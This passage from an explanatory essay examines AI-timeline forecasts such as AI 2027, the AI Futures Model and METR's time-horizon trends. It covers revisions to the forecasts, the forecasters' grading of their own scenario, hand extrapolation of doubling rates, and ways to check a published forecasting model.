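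The third claim needs more evidence, because people can have other grounds for the same estimate. The physicist drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, without endorsing any of them. If METR's long-run trend continues, AI reaches Jurkovic's required horizon in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. If the faster trend of 2024–25 continues without accelerating further, the dates are mid-2027 and mid-2029. If progress levels off, AI may never reach either. So someone could take 2027 seriously by assuming only that the recent trend would continue and that Jurkovic's threshold was about right. The critique removed much of the model's apparent support for 2027, but it didn't show that giving that year a modest probability was unreasonable.

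### What happened to the forecasts

Lifland revised both methods in May 2025. The median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the median from the other method moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, added 13 months to the first median and eight to the second. Lifland credited another critic, Peter Johnson, with suggesting or inspiring the changes.

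In December the team replaced both methods with a new model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than the old model did. The team attributed the change mainly to better modelling of the automation of AI research, and said the improvements had changed its views more than new evidence had. If rethinking a model can move its forecast that far, readers should allow for at least that much error in the next version.

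The new model depends on the same kind of assumption as the old one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing the one input that controls whether horizon growth accelerates can move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures model has 33 inputs, and METR's simpler alternative has eight. Lifland told AXRP that he now gives about a 90% chance that growth accelerates, up from 45%, but his estimate of how strongly it does so covers a wide range.

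The forecasts moved earlier again during 2026. In April, Kokotajlo shortened his timeline for the automation of coding, and AI Futures Project reported a similar shift for Lifland. In August, according to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo still gave only a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, the whole team expected one in 2027.

The team has therefore returned to roughly the date in its original scenario, but this doesn't show that the 2025 model was sound, because the November forecast rests mainly on evidence that didn't exist in 2025, METR's report about Anthropic. Even if a Superhuman AI Researcher does arrive next year, the 2025 model will still have had a bug, and METR's 11 data points will still have been too few to choose between the curves.

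### Grading the scenario

The team has also compared real progress with the scenario in *AI 2027*. In February 2026 it estimated that real progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August the AI Futures Project estimated 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, events that the scenario places 12 months apart would happen 16 months apart.

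The difference between the two gradings doesn't necessarily mean AI sped up. For the August grading, the team dropped its mid-2025 predictions about benchmarks and its late-2025 predictions about computing power. It also began to estimate separately how much AI speeds up research inside companies and how much publicly available AI does.

The team recorded its errors too. The largest numerical one was its forecast of how prominent AI would become in a survey of public concerns. In the scenario, China consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. The team also overestimated how secure the leading company would be.

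Self-grading like this lets readers see which predictions failed and makes those failures harder for the team to forget. But the team chose the measures and had to estimate some of the results, such as how much AI has sped up research inside companies. It has also lowered its estimate of that speedup at the start of the scenario, which makes progress on that measure look slower. More importantly, the August grading stops before the most disputed part of the scenario, in which AI automates coding and then improves itself to superintelligence within about a year.

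We can grade one part of the 2025 model without relying on the team's judgement. The 80% horizon grew from 15 minutes in March 2025 to 3.1 hours in May 2026. The table compares this growth with three curves that leave out any speedup from AI doing research.

| Assumption | 80% horizon in May 2026 | 80% horizon in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months, METR's trend for 2019–25 | 1 hour | 7 hours |
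| Doubles every 4.5 months | 2.2 hours | 40 hours |
| First doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one 10% less | 2.9 hours | 1,500 hours |
| Measured | 3.1 hours | – |

The seven-month trend was clearly too slow. The accelerating curve came closest, but the constant 4.5-month curve was only about half a doubling too low, a gap that could come from measurement error or one unusually good system. But by the end of 2027, the accelerating and 4.5-month curves differ by a factor of nearly 40. We could learn much more in the next year than we did in the last one, provided that METR can measure horizons that long.

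METR's report on Anthropic is another outside check, this time on how much AI speeds up AI research. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the company's roughly twofold acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this means a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, five months ahead of the scenario. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall acceleration from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If the 1.7 comes from raising 2 to the power of 0.8, the same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end and 2.4 at the high end. A 1.2-fold speedup could easily put reality behind the scenario.

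Outsiders can't check the estimate. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the company redacted the most important evidence because it could help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

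### Extending METR's trend by hand

We can do a simple version of the time-horizon forecast without a computer model. METR estimated that an early version of Mythos had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. A work-year is 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, so reaching a work-year horizon from 16 hours takes about seven doublings (2⁷ = 128).

In January 2026 METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023 and every 196 days since 2019. At those rates, the seven doublings needed to reach a one-year horizon would take 1.7, 2.5 or 3.8 years. Counting from spring 2026, AI would get there between about the end of 2027 and the end of 2029.

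That range comes only from choosing which past years to count. The 80% horizon was much shorter, at 3.1 hours, so it must double more times. Lifland and Jurkovic also disagreed about what the target horizon should be.

| Starting and required horizons | Doublings | At 89 days each | At 131 days each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon: 16 hours to 1 work-year | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 3.7 years |
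| 80% horizon: 3.1 hours to 1 work-year | 9.3 | 2.3 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 80% horizon: 3.1 hours to 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 6.3 | 1.5 years | 2.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 80% horizon: 3.1 hours to 10 years (Lifland) | 12.7 | 3.1 years | 4.5 years | 6.8 years |

The last three rows assume that the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon, as it roughly did between 2019 and 2025. Using only published trends and the two authors' median thresholds, we now get dates from late 2027 to early 2033.

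The starting point is uncertain too. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are that long. If the true figure was 32 hours, we need one fewer doubling, which moves the estimated date three to six and a half months earlier.

The target horizon is harder to assess. METR's tasks mostly come with clear instructions and a way of checking the answer. Real research often lacks both, and it also requires deciding which projects are worth doing. An AI system with a one-year horizon on METR's tasks might therefore still be unable to replace a researcher for a year. Lifland tried to allow for such differences when he raised the required horizon from six months to ten years. He chose this 20-fold increase, which is more than four doublings, by judgement.

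### How to check a published model

The first check is to reproduce the model's results with the original code and inputs. This can expose parts of the written explanation that don't affect the forecast. For example, Lifland and Jurkovic described fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores on RE-Bench, but the physicist found that the program never used the curve. It used dates that the forecasters had set by judgement. They had listed those dates in a table, but a reader could easily have thought that the curve produced them.

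The next check is to vary each input over the range its author documents, and to ask whether that range is wide enough. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI scores on RE-Bench would level off at about 2.0. They reported that moving this ceiling up or down by 0.25 changed the date by only half a year. But AI needed a score of 1.5 to match the best people, and even their lowest ceiling, about 1.75, was above that. If they had tried a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have matched the best people. The physicist fitted the ceiling to the data and got about 0.5, which Lifland rejected because existing solutions already scored 1.0. We can't learn much from either test without independent evidence about the highest possible score.

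The AI Futures Project's August forecast includes a much simpler model that shows how to do this well. It starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift will be about 20 when AI can replace all of a company's programmers. The amount above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automation of coding in about May 2028.

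Kokotajlo took 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value for current uplift, and cited a survey of Anthropic staff that gave 4. In the model, coding automation arrives in spring 2030 with 1.04 and in autumn 2027 with 4, so better measurements of current uplift would narrow the forecast considerably.

The third step is to replace the model's functional form, the kind of curve it assumes, with another that is about as plausible. The choice of curve matters more the further the model extrapolates. If the first doubling takes 89 days, seven doublings take 1.7 years at a constant rate and 1.3 years if each takes 10% less time than the last. The 12.7 doublings needed to reach Lifland's threshold take 3.1 years at the constant rate and 1.8 years on the accelerating curve.

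A model's list of steps is also an assumption that we can change. *Comments on AI 2027* objects to adding up the gaps between a benchmark and real work, because people tend to discover more gaps once AI has crossed the first ones. Lifland had allowed 5.5 months for gaps that nobody had thought of. A sceptic can raise that to three years and see how much the forecast changes.

The next check is to run the model on past data, ideally by giving it only the data available at some earlier date and comparing its predictions with what happened next. Lifland told AXRP that he was conflicted about how much weight to give such tests, since his reasons for expecting horizons to accelerate don't depend much on past data. His position is consistent, but it means a good fit to the past can't strongly support his view either, though a bad fit can still expose a mistake, as it did with the speedup formula.

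Checking the model can also show that its output differs from its author's own estimate. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the 2025 forecast, got a median of 2032 from the benchmarks-and-gaps method but gave 2033 as its overall view. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* explains that governments might intervene, companies might have setbacks, and the leading companies might not make superhuman coders their top priority. A reader who thinks the model already allows for those delays can use 2032 instead.

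The new model gave a median of late 2030 for the automation of coding, but Lifland set his own at mid-2032, partly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, before anyone discovered the bug, and later said his adjusted date looked better than the model's.

Other adjustments are harder to assess. Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same model with different inputs, but Lifland wrote in an explanation for the AI Futures Project that their biggest remaining difference was probably "a pure vibes-level difference". Based on recent progress in coding agents, Kokotajlo felt that automation would come in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland felt it would take longer. Checking the model can't help us decide which of them to believe.
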